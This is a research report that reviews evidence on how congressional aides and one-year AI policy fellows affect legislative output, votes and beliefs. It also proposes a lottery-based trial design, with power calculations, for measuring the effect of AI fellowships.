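Ordinary congressional aides, unlike fellows, number in the thousands. Political scientists have used House payroll records and staff directories to estimate how much aides affect what an office produces and how its member votes. These estimates give rough limits on how much difference one more person in an office can make.

### How much of an office's output comes from aides

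An office may produce many bills because its aides are good, or because an energetic member attracts good aides. Kao and Ji (2025), in *Puppetmasters or Pawns?*, separated these explanations by following aides who moved between offices. If an office produces more bills after an aide arrives and the aide's old office produces fewer, the aide probably explains part of the difference. Kao and Ji matched House payroll records from 2016 to 2022 with the bills that members sponsored or cosponsored at introduction. Their main sample had about 2,800 aides who changed offices.

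Aides accounted for about 40 per cent of the gap in bills between the more and less productive halves of offices. Other versions of the calculation gave 37 to 65 per cent, and Kao and Ji got the highest figure when they included aides who never changed offices. For bills that left committee or passed the House, the simplest version gave only 20 to 25 per cent, which makes sense because committee staff and party leaders take over at that point.

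The 40 per cent is the combined work of several people, since offices in the main sample averaged about five such aides. The average aide added about 1.4 bills a quarter, or five to six a year, in offices that averaged about 65 bills a year. The median aide added almost none, because most aides answer constituents, deal with the press or run the office. Legislative aides had three to four times as much effect as people in other jobs, which suggests they added roughly ten bills a year on average. A few very productive people raise that average, so a typical legislative aide adds fewer.

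Each bill in this count is also a small contribution. At 65 bills a year each, the 435 House members would account for about 28,000, but Kao and Ji put the output of the whole Congress at a little over 10,000. The count must therefore include the same bill for several members, and much of what aides add is their member's signature on a bill another office wrote.

The main threat to these estimates is that aides do not move at random. A member who is about to become busier may hire good people first. Kao and Ji found no sign that an office's output was changing before the aide arrived, and it shifted in the quarter of the move. That rules out slow trends, but not a sudden event, such as a new committee seat, that could lead a member to hire an aide and sign more bills in the same month. They also tried predicting moves from election defeats and ordinary turnover, but the resulting share, about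 85 per cent, was too imprecise to rely on. A lobbyist may also follow a favourite aide to the new office and bring draft bills, which the method would credit to the aide.

### Experience and numbers

*How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues, 2018) compares how far House members' own bills advanced from 1997 to 2013 with how many years the members' legislative aides had worked in Congress. Its score for each member gives more credit the further a bill advances and the more important the bill is, and averages 1 across the House.

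| Members | Five more years of experience for | Change in the member's score |
|---|---|---|
| All | The legislative staff in total | About 3%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Committee chairs | The legislative staff in total | 14% |
| First-term members | The legislative staff in total | 11% |
| All | The longest-serving legislative aide | 17% |
| Committee chairs | The longest-serving legislative aide | 36% |

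The effect is large for chairs. A chair whose longest-serving aide had three more years' experience gained about one point, roughly equal to getting one more major bill into law.

Most of these figures compare each member with the same member at other times, which controls for lasting traits such as a talent for legislation. Crosson and colleagues say this answers the objection that keen lawmakers hire better staff, but it does so only if a member's keenness never changes. A member who decides to take lawmaking more seriously may hire an experienced aide as a result, and the comparison would then attribute the effect of the member's new commitment to the aide. The first-term figure is weaker still, since it compares different members.

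Crosson and colleagues found no link between a member's score and either the number of legislative aides or the money spent on them. Among results on ordinary staff, this is the least encouraging for fellowships, because a fellow is an extra aide who is usually new to Congress. But the score leaves out amendments, letters and hearings, so a fellow could help get a provision into the annual defence bill without raising the member's score.

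Losing staff may matter more than not having extra staff. In 1995 the House abolished its legislative service organisations, groups of members who pooled money for shared aides. The members who had led these groups became less effective afterwards, according to LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker*. The case is useful because the House imposed the loss on all of them at once. But Democrats lost their majority in the same month, which weakens the comparison because members in the minority get fewer bills passed whatever their staffing.

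### Whether aides change members' votes

Montgomery and Nyhan (2017), in *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives*, also followed aides between offices, but to test whether members who had employed the same person became more alike. They covered seven Congresses, from 1997 to 2010, and linked two members if an aide had worked for both during a given Congress or the previous two. They controlled for other sources of similarity, such as party, seniority, committee posts and the district's presidential vote.

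Members who shared a senior aide, such as a chief of staff, had slightly more similar effectiveness scores. Montgomery and Nyhan's model predicted that a member would score 0.043 points higher if the colleagues who shared their senior aides scored one point higher. When links through policy aides were also counted, the figure fell to 0.013, which was not distinguishable from zero. For voting records, links through senior aides alone made no detectable difference, but the figure was 0.028 when policy aides were included. A member linked to more liberal colleagues would therefore move less than 3 per cent of the distance towards them.

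This voting estimate comes closest to covering fellows, because Montgomery and Nyhan counted people with the title of fellow as policy aides. They did not report separate results for fellows.

Similar members may simply hire similar people. To check this, Montgomery and Nyhan repeated the analysis with links that should have had no effect because they came from lower-level office staff or from senior aides who had not yet moved. They found no clear effect, but the margins of error for voting, and for aides who had not yet moved, were wide enough to include the original estimates. They concluded that influence and like-minded hiring probably both contributed.

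Kao and Ji found that an aide's effect on the number of bills disappeared in the quarter the aide left. This is another reason to doubt Montgomery and Nyhan's argument, which assumes that aides have a lasting effect on their old offices. An aide might still have a lasting influence on a member's opinions, or keep the old and new offices in touch.

Kao and Ji also examined whether aides shift the politics of the bills their office supports. On the ordinary left–right scale, members accounted for 70 per cent of the differences between offices. Within each party, aides seemed to pull extreme members towards the middle, but this effect nearly disappeared when Kao and Ji measured the bills' positions differently.

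Aides mattered far more on a second scale, which captures disagreements that do not follow the left–right divide. There they accounted for 78 per cent of the differences between offices. This is the strongest evidence in these studies that aides can change the direction of policy, but it is fragile. Political scientists disagree about what the second scale measures. The positions come only from the small minority of bills that reached a recorded vote, and the calculation assumes that the aides who produce the most bills also have the most say over their content.

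### What aides believe and whom they ask

Aides can also influence a member by misinforming them. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2018), Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes surveyed senior aides in 2016 about what their constituents thought of matters such as raising the minimum wage and repealing the Affordable Care Act. The aides systematically misjudged their constituents' opinions, and those who relied more on conservative and business groups misjudged them more.

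Such groups may have misled the aides who listened to them, or aides with conservative views may have chosen conservative sources and assumed that voters agreed with them. The survey included two experiments to help separate these explanations, but the link with interest groups comes from comparing aides who had chosen their own sources.

A fellow could be one of those sources on AI. If an office's beliefs follow the people it consults, a fellow who works there all year is better placed to influence them than a lobbyist who visits twice. But Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues studied beliefs about voters, on subjects where voters had opinions. They did not study whether a technical adviser can change what a senior aide thinks about testing AI models.

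The best evidence comes from scientists who spent a year in Congress as fellows, mostly in members' personal offices. Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues (2024), in *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence-based policymaking*, compared how these fellows and the legislative aides they worked alongside used science, whether to help the office reach a decision or to defend one it had already made. The researchers expected fellows to do more to help reach decisions, because they had training and a whole year to look into things.

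*Comparing Scientists' and Non-Scientists' Use of Science in Congress* (Azma, 2024) found that both groups used science mainly to defend settled positions. The split was almost the same for each, at about 70 per cent for defending positions and 30 per cent for reaching them. Faunalytics' *Congress Treats Science As A Rhetorical Tool* reports that 58 per cent of the fellows said other considerations had outweighed the science.

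Two of Akerlof's co-authors had worked for AAAS, so a result that did not support their hypothesis deserves some weight. The comparison is also stronger because fellows and aides worked under similar bosses. But people reported on their own behaviour, and a fellow may not notice when a memo written to defend a position has changed that position.

Fellows found it easier than aides to use science. Aides struggled most when their office had not yet taken a position. They lacked time, did not know whom to ask and found the material hard to follow. In *Helping Scientists and Engineers Work With Congress* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025), Akerlof writes that research has the best chance of informing decisions about new technologies on which the parties have not yet taken sides.

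There is also evidence that research helps bills advance, but it is much weaker. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, cites a study in which bills that used the language of research were 2.2 times as likely to get out of committee and 82 per cent more likely to become law. A fellow could add such language in an afternoon, but doing so is very unlikely to double a bill's chances. Sponsors with capable staff and a serious interest in the subject probably both cite more research and push harder for their bills.

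### What carries over to a one-year AI fellow

Aides in Kao and Ji's main sample made a difference as soon as they changed offices, but they already knew how Congress worked. Most of the TechCongress fellows in Shorr's study needed up to two months to settle in. If the average legislative aide adds ten bills a year, about a sixth of what an office signs, ten is a generous upper limit for a newcomer.

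Fellows can help produce bills despite their low rank. Kao and Ji found that chiefs of staff contributed less to the number of bills than people in non-legislative jobs, probably because chiefs of staff have an office to run. A fellow working as a legislative aide is at the level that does most of the drafting. Getting a bill passed is harder from that position because it takes relationships with other offices and party leaders. Montgomery and Nyhan found effects on legislative success only for senior aides.

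It matters more that fellows leave after a year. If they are like the aides Kao and Ji studied, the office's output returns to its old level as soon as they leave. Their bills and letters remain, as does anything the member learned, but the extra work stops unless the office hires the fellow or finds another.

The case that fellows had a larger effect depends on AI being an unusual subject. Kao and Ji found that aides in the same office are close substitutes, which suggests that colleagues could do much of a fellow's work. But they counted bills on every subject, and an aide who can replace a colleague on transport and housing may not be able to do so on chip export controls. However, a science fellow who worked for Senator Jon Ossoff wrote for the American Geophysical Union (AGU) in 2023 that evaluating policy options does not usually take much specialist knowledge. The exception was a peat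 swamp in Georgia, because the fellow had studied peat swamps.

These studies could also miss a large effect on a narrow subject. Suppose an office signs 65 bills a year, three of them on AI, and a fellow doubles the AI bills to six. The total rises by less than 5 per cent, which would be too small to distinguish from normal year-to-year variation.

The studies suggest that fellows modestly increase an office's capacity. Aides clearly affect how much an office produces, and a fellow doing an aide's job should too. Fellows probably have much less effect on whether bills become law, except perhaps in a committee chair's office, where experienced aides seem to help most.

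Evidence for a steering effect is weaker and depends on the date. In 2023 few members had a fixed position on AI, and the proposals did not divide neatly by party, so AI was close to the kind of issue where Kao and Ji found aides most influential. A fellow's advantage over other aides was probably greatest then, because offices were still deciding what they thought. By late 2026 members had sponsored bills, taken sides on chip exports and heard administration officials attack effective altruism by name. Offices are now more likely to ask a new fellow for arguments to support a position than for help choosing one.

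Even for 2023, the results imply only that an aide's views can affect an office's policy. None of these studies compared fellows' views with those of the people who would otherwise have advised the member, and the accusation that fellows steered policy depends on a difference between the two.

Kao and Ji's method could test the capacity effect directly. Payroll records omit fellows, so the method currently attributes their work from 2016 to 2022 to their colleagues or to the member. TechCongress knows which offices hosted its fellows and when, so a researcher could add those placements to the data. With 40 year-long House placements, the margin of error would be about 1.6 bills a quarter, based on how much an office's output normally varies. That would be enough to detect a fellow as productive as the average legislative aide, but probably not one half as productive.

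## What randomised experiments with legislators show

Studies that follow aides between offices cannot quite rule out that keen members attract good aides. Choosing at random which offices get help solves this problem because keen members are then, on average, equally common in offices that get help and offices that don't. No known trial has assigned fellows at random, but a few researchers have randomly assigned smaller amounts of expertise, such as a meeting with a scientist, a staff briefing or an email.

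### Congressional offices matched with researchers

In 2019 Crowley, Scott and colleagues tested the Research-to-Policy Collaboration in Congress, reporting the results in *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*. They recruited 96 offices and randomly divided them into two groups. For one group, the collaboration's staff asked aides what their member wanted to do about children and families, found researchers who knew those subjects, trained them in how Congress works and arranged meetings. The researchers then answered requests for briefs, testimony or comments on draft text. The other group received only publicly available research material.

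*Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* reports that ten offices made 79 requests for help in an earlier pilot. The most common was for a review of ways to prevent a problem, according to *Bridging Public Health Research and State-Level Policy*.

In the six months after the main trial began, the offices introduced 405 bills on children and families, 108 of which contained research language. Offices with matched researchers were no more likely than the others to introduce a bill on children and families, but 23.3 per cent more of them introduced at least one with research language, and about 21 per cent fewer introduced one without it.

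Crowley and colleagues do not give a margin of error for the 23.3 per cent, but their other percentages fit a sample of 92 offices, 60 of which introduced a bill with research language. If the two groups were about equal in size and the figure is in percentage points, the margin is about 20 points, so the true difference could be from 4 to 43 points. If the figure is a relative increase, the gap is only about 14 points and could easily be due to chance. Crowley and Scott called the result statistically significant in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, an article they wrote for Issues in Science and Technology, so they probably meant percentage points. They had also designed the scheme they were testing.

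Aides in the first group rated research 7 per cent more valuable for understanding issues than aides in the second group did. The groups did not differ in how they rated its value for making particular decisions or defending positions. Aides who had just received free help may have felt they should praise it.

The offices' bills are better evidence than the aides' opinions, but research language in a bill is weak evidence of a change in law. The coders counted a bill if it cited a study, quoted statistics or merely called for more research. An AI bill could qualify by requiring a report on safety testing, without changing what any developer has to do.

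Most bills also never become law. If 100 offices received matched researchers, about 23 more of them would introduce a bill with research language. At a 2 per cent chance of passing, an average of about 0.5 of those bills would become law, and any that did might have passed without the research language.

Bills with research language do pass more often. Crowley and Scott mention a review of federal behavioural health bills, where those citing scientific evidence were more than three times as likely to become law. The link looks much weaker in the states. *Evidence use in child welfare policy tied to legislative success across states* (Butti, 2026) covers 27,703 bills about child abuse and neglect. Those that became law were about 25 to 27 per cent more likely to contain research language. Neither comparison was randomised, so capable sponsors may again explain the link.

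Penn State's *Testing Strategies to Improve Substance Misuse Prevention Research Use in State Policy* describes a larger, ongoing trial of the same scheme in 30 state legislatures, with a target of 300 officials. The main registered outcome is again research language in bills. The trial began in April 2023, and its registry entry lists March 2027 as the completion date.

### Briefings for state legislators

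Zelizer tested whether information changes the positions legislators take in *Legislating while Learning* (2018). As an intern for the veterans' caucus of an unnamed state legislature, Zelizer briefed legislators in person on what pending bills would do, their cost and the problem they addressed. The experiment covered 76 legislators and 16 bills. For each legislator, a lottery picked four bills to brief and left the other twelve for comparison, giving 304 briefed legislator-bill pairs and 912 unbriefed ones.

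Legislators cosponsored 13.5 per cent of the bills in their briefings and 8.1 per cent of the bills they had not been told about, a difference of 5.4 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.1 to 9.6). After adjusting for differences between legislators and between bills, the estimate is 5.0 points (1.6 to 8.4).

One of the 16 bills contained a drafting error, which the briefings pointed out. Legislators briefed on it were 16 percentage points less likely to cosponsor it and 17 points less likely to vote for it. The margins of error are about 23 and 17 points, and Zelizer singled this bill out only after the experiment, so the result is suggestive at best. The sponsor had corrected the error before the vote, yet some briefed legislators apparently still withheld their support. A single briefing can go out of date, but an aide in the office could have told the member about the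 correction.

Briefings also seemed to work mainly on legislators who already tended to support the sponsor's bills. If so, information helps members act on their leanings but does little to change them, which would be evidence against a steering effect. However, the pattern is statistically clear only when Zelizer measured those leanings in the same session as the experiment. With records from the previous session, which the briefings could not have affected, the pattern could be due to chance.

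The experiment has one close replication, conducted in the same legislature in 2016 and reported in *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023). A caucus staffer briefed some members on 16 veterans' bills, while a disabled veteran who campaigned on the issue gave others the same information. Legislators supported 26.7 per cent of the bills on which the staffer was assigned to brief them, against 16.3 per cent in the control group. But by chance the staffer's share included two especially popular bills. After adjusting for this, the effect was 4.0 percentage points, with an interval from about −2 to 10. Camp and colleagues nonetheless describe the staffer's information as influential.

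The two estimates agree well. Their precision-weighted average is about 4.8 points, with an interval from 1.8 to 7.7. Both come from one legislature with few staff, no veterans' committee and, at the time of the first experiment, no registered lobbyist for veterans. Information about veterans' issues was scarcer there than information about AI is in Congress.

The campaigner's briefings had no detectable effect (−1.2 points, with a margin of about 4). In three further trials in a northern state, emails from professional lobbyists also had no detectable effect on whether legislators tweeted support for education funding. Camp and colleagues suggest that legislators trust nonpartisan staff more. They also cite an experiment in which lobbyists changed legislators' positions only when they took the legislators' aides to dinner, which suggests that familiarity matters as much as content.

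Information also spreads between legislators. Zelizer found that legislators who shared an office with a briefed colleague moved nearly 80 per cent as much as the colleague did. In *When one state legislator changes their position, expect others to follow* (2019), he argues that researchers should treat legislators as interdependent. *Caucus Conversations Double Lawmaker Support, But Bills Rarely Change* summarises two more of his experiments, in which a bipartisan caucus discussed randomly chosen bills. Support for those bills rose, but the bills seldom changed.

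### Trials by email

Email trials are cheap enough to include thousands of offices. During the pandemic, Scott, Collier and colleagues emailed up to 75 short research summaries to state legislators on health committees (*SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, 2023). About 3,030 legislators received the summaries and about 1,020 did not. Those who received them wrote 24 per cent more social media posts about COVID-19 containing research language (interval 4 to 48 per cent). The researchers did not check whether the posts were accurate.

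Only one of these trials concerned AI. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* describes how researchers and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Emails with expert information got 28 per cent more clicks and webinar sign-ups than emails about the think tank itself, and emails with a story got 34 per cent more. Offices in states with less experience of AI policy responded more. This is consistent with fellows having had the most influence in 2023, but an office can click on a link without taking any further action.

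More recent studies have looked at how officials use evidence, but have not supplied them with expertise. The People Lab's *What policymakers want* (2026) used a survey experiment in which 1,713 local policymakers weighed different kinds of evidence. *The Democratic Dilemma Among Elites* (2025) found that legislators learn about policy much as the public does, but hold accurate beliefs by the time they vote. If the legislative process corrects most mistakes anyway, a well-informed adviser matters most while members are still choosing which bills to write or support.

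### From a briefing to a year in the office

A fellow gives an office far more help than any of these experiments did. Kiri Wagstaff, a machine-learning specialist who had spent 19 years at a NASA laboratory, served as AI adviser to Senator Mark Kelly in 2023 and 2024 (Wagstaff 2026). An adviser in that position can answer questions on the day they come up, read successive drafts and learn which arguments persuade the senator. A matched researcher helps only when asked, which requires an aide who knows enough to ask.

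The fellow also works inside the office. *"R&D" Means Something Different on Capitol Hill*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, drew on interviews with 30 senior congressional aides. Nearly all ranked party leaders, committee staff and lobbyists above universities and think tanks as sources of information. Aides may rank a fellow higher because the fellow is a colleague.

These differences suggest that a fellow has a larger effect than a briefing. But a fellow also does ordinary office work that someone else would have done, while an unsolicited briefing on a neglected bill replaces almost no existing work. The experiments make it likely that expertise can change what legislators sign and how they word bills, but they don't measure how much fellows change either.

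### A lottery for AI fellows

A direct test would need more willing offices than fellows. Offices and fellows would interview one another as they do now and list the matches they would accept. The programme would then pair offices of the same chamber and party with similar committee seats, and toss a coin to decide which of the two gets the fellow. The other office would be free to hire a specialist or find a fellow elsewhere. The difference between the groups would then exclude displacement within the office, which nobody has been able to measure.

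If reviewers rank 30 finalists as equally good and have 15 places, choosing fellows by lottery would show how the fellowship affects careers. It would not show how fellows affect the offices they join, because those offices get a fellow whoever wins.

Before the draw, the programme would publish which outcomes it will count and how, so that nobody could later pick whichever result looked best. For offices, the main outcomes would be the AI bills the member leads, the AI questions they ask at hearings or send to witnesses afterwards, and whether the office has a paid AI post a year after the placement. To test for steering, the programme would measure the share of those bills and questions that concern catastrophic risk. The people classifying them should not know which offices won the draw.

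The number of placements limits what such a trial could detect. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of finding a real effect, and a result that chance alone would produce only one time in 20. With equal groups, the smallest difference that meets both conditions is roughly:

2.8 × √(2s² ÷ n)

Here n is the number of offices in each group and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much offices differ. If offices without a fellow ask an average of 10 AI questions a year, with a standard deviation of 8, the smallest detectable difference with 15 offices in each group is 2.8 × √(128 ÷ 15), or about 8 questions. With 40 offices in each group, it is 2.8 × √(128 ÷ 40), or about 5.

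For yes-or-no outcomes, 2s² becomes p(1 − p) + q(1 − q), where p and q are the shares of "yes" outcomes in the two groups. The starting values below are assumptions. The first lies between the share for senators known to host fellows and the share for other senators on Steptoe's tracker.

| Outcome without a fellow | Detectable with 15 per group | With 40 | With 120 (three years of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
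| 40% of offices lead an AI bill | 84% | 70% | 58% |
| 10 AI hearing questions a year | 18 | 15 | 13 |
| 10% of offices have a paid AI post a year later | 52% | 35% | 23% |
| 60% of applicants work in policy two years later | 97% | 86% | 77% |

A study of a single class of 15 fellows could therefore detect a near doubling in the number of hearing questions their offices asked, but would usually miss a 50 per cent rise. Detecting a rise from 10 to 12 questions would take about 250 offices in each group, or nearly all of Congress in total. Measuring the effect on new laws is impractical, because detecting a doubling in a bill's chance of passing, from 2 to 4 per cent, would take more than 1,100 bills in each group.

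Even 40 congressional placements a year is optimistic, given how few TechCongress and Horizon have made so far. Adjusting for each office's record from the year before would shrink the detectable differences by a fifth if that record has a correlation of 0.6 with the following year's. Imperfect take-up would make effects harder to detect. If 90 per cent of winning offices and 20 per cent of losing ones end up with a fellow, an effect of 5 questions would be measured as 3.5.

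Careers are the most promising outcome to measure, because 40 applicants in each group would be enough to detect the 30-point effect that Linos and colleagues estimated.

### Objections to drawing lots

Programmes would object that random assignment might send a fellow to the wrong office. Limiting the draw to matches that both sides have accepted would address most of this concern, but the result would then apply only to offices that were close alternatives, not to a perfect match that the programme made outside the lottery.

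The programme could admit its clear favourites directly and draw lots among applicants with similar interview scores. This can seem unfair to whoever is slightly better, but the scores cannot reliably separate the fourteenth-best candidate from the seventeenth. The Arkansas legislature has also used lots, to settle ties in seniority, and Broockman and Butler's *Do Better Committee Assignments Meaningfully Benefit Legislators?* used those draws to study the value of committee seats.

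Withholding help from an office is harder to justify ethically when the help is plentiful. Scott and colleagues sent their emails to three-quarters of the legislators because, during a pandemic, it seemed wrong to deny information to more people than the statistics required. Fellows are already scarce, so a lottery changes which offices get one but not how many go without.

Some members may dislike being subjects of an experiment, particularly one run by a programme whose donors are a political target. Federal research rules exempt much research on public officials, and Columbia University's reviewers judged the lobbying trials to be minimal risk, but a legal exemption would not prevent hostile press coverage. Crowley and colleagues got the agreement of 96 offices before assigning them to groups. A fellowship could do the same, measure outcomes from public records and give the analysis to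 researchers its donors do not fund.

Spillover is harder to fix. If a fellow briefs aides in a losing office, that office improves along with the fellow's own, and the trial understates the effect. Penn State's *Building the science of evidence-informed prevention policy* describes a state trial designed to allow for evidence spreading within a state. Congress is a single legislature, so a trial there could only record such contacts and check whether losing offices on the fellow's committee changed more than other losing offices.

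A trial that measures the average effect can also miss rare but important cases. If one fellow in 40 changes an important law and the rest change little, the trial will probably detect no effect. Process tracing is better suited to that possibility. Programmes may also fear that critics would treat a null result from a small trial as proof that fellows are useless, so the registered plan should state how large an effect the trial could miss.
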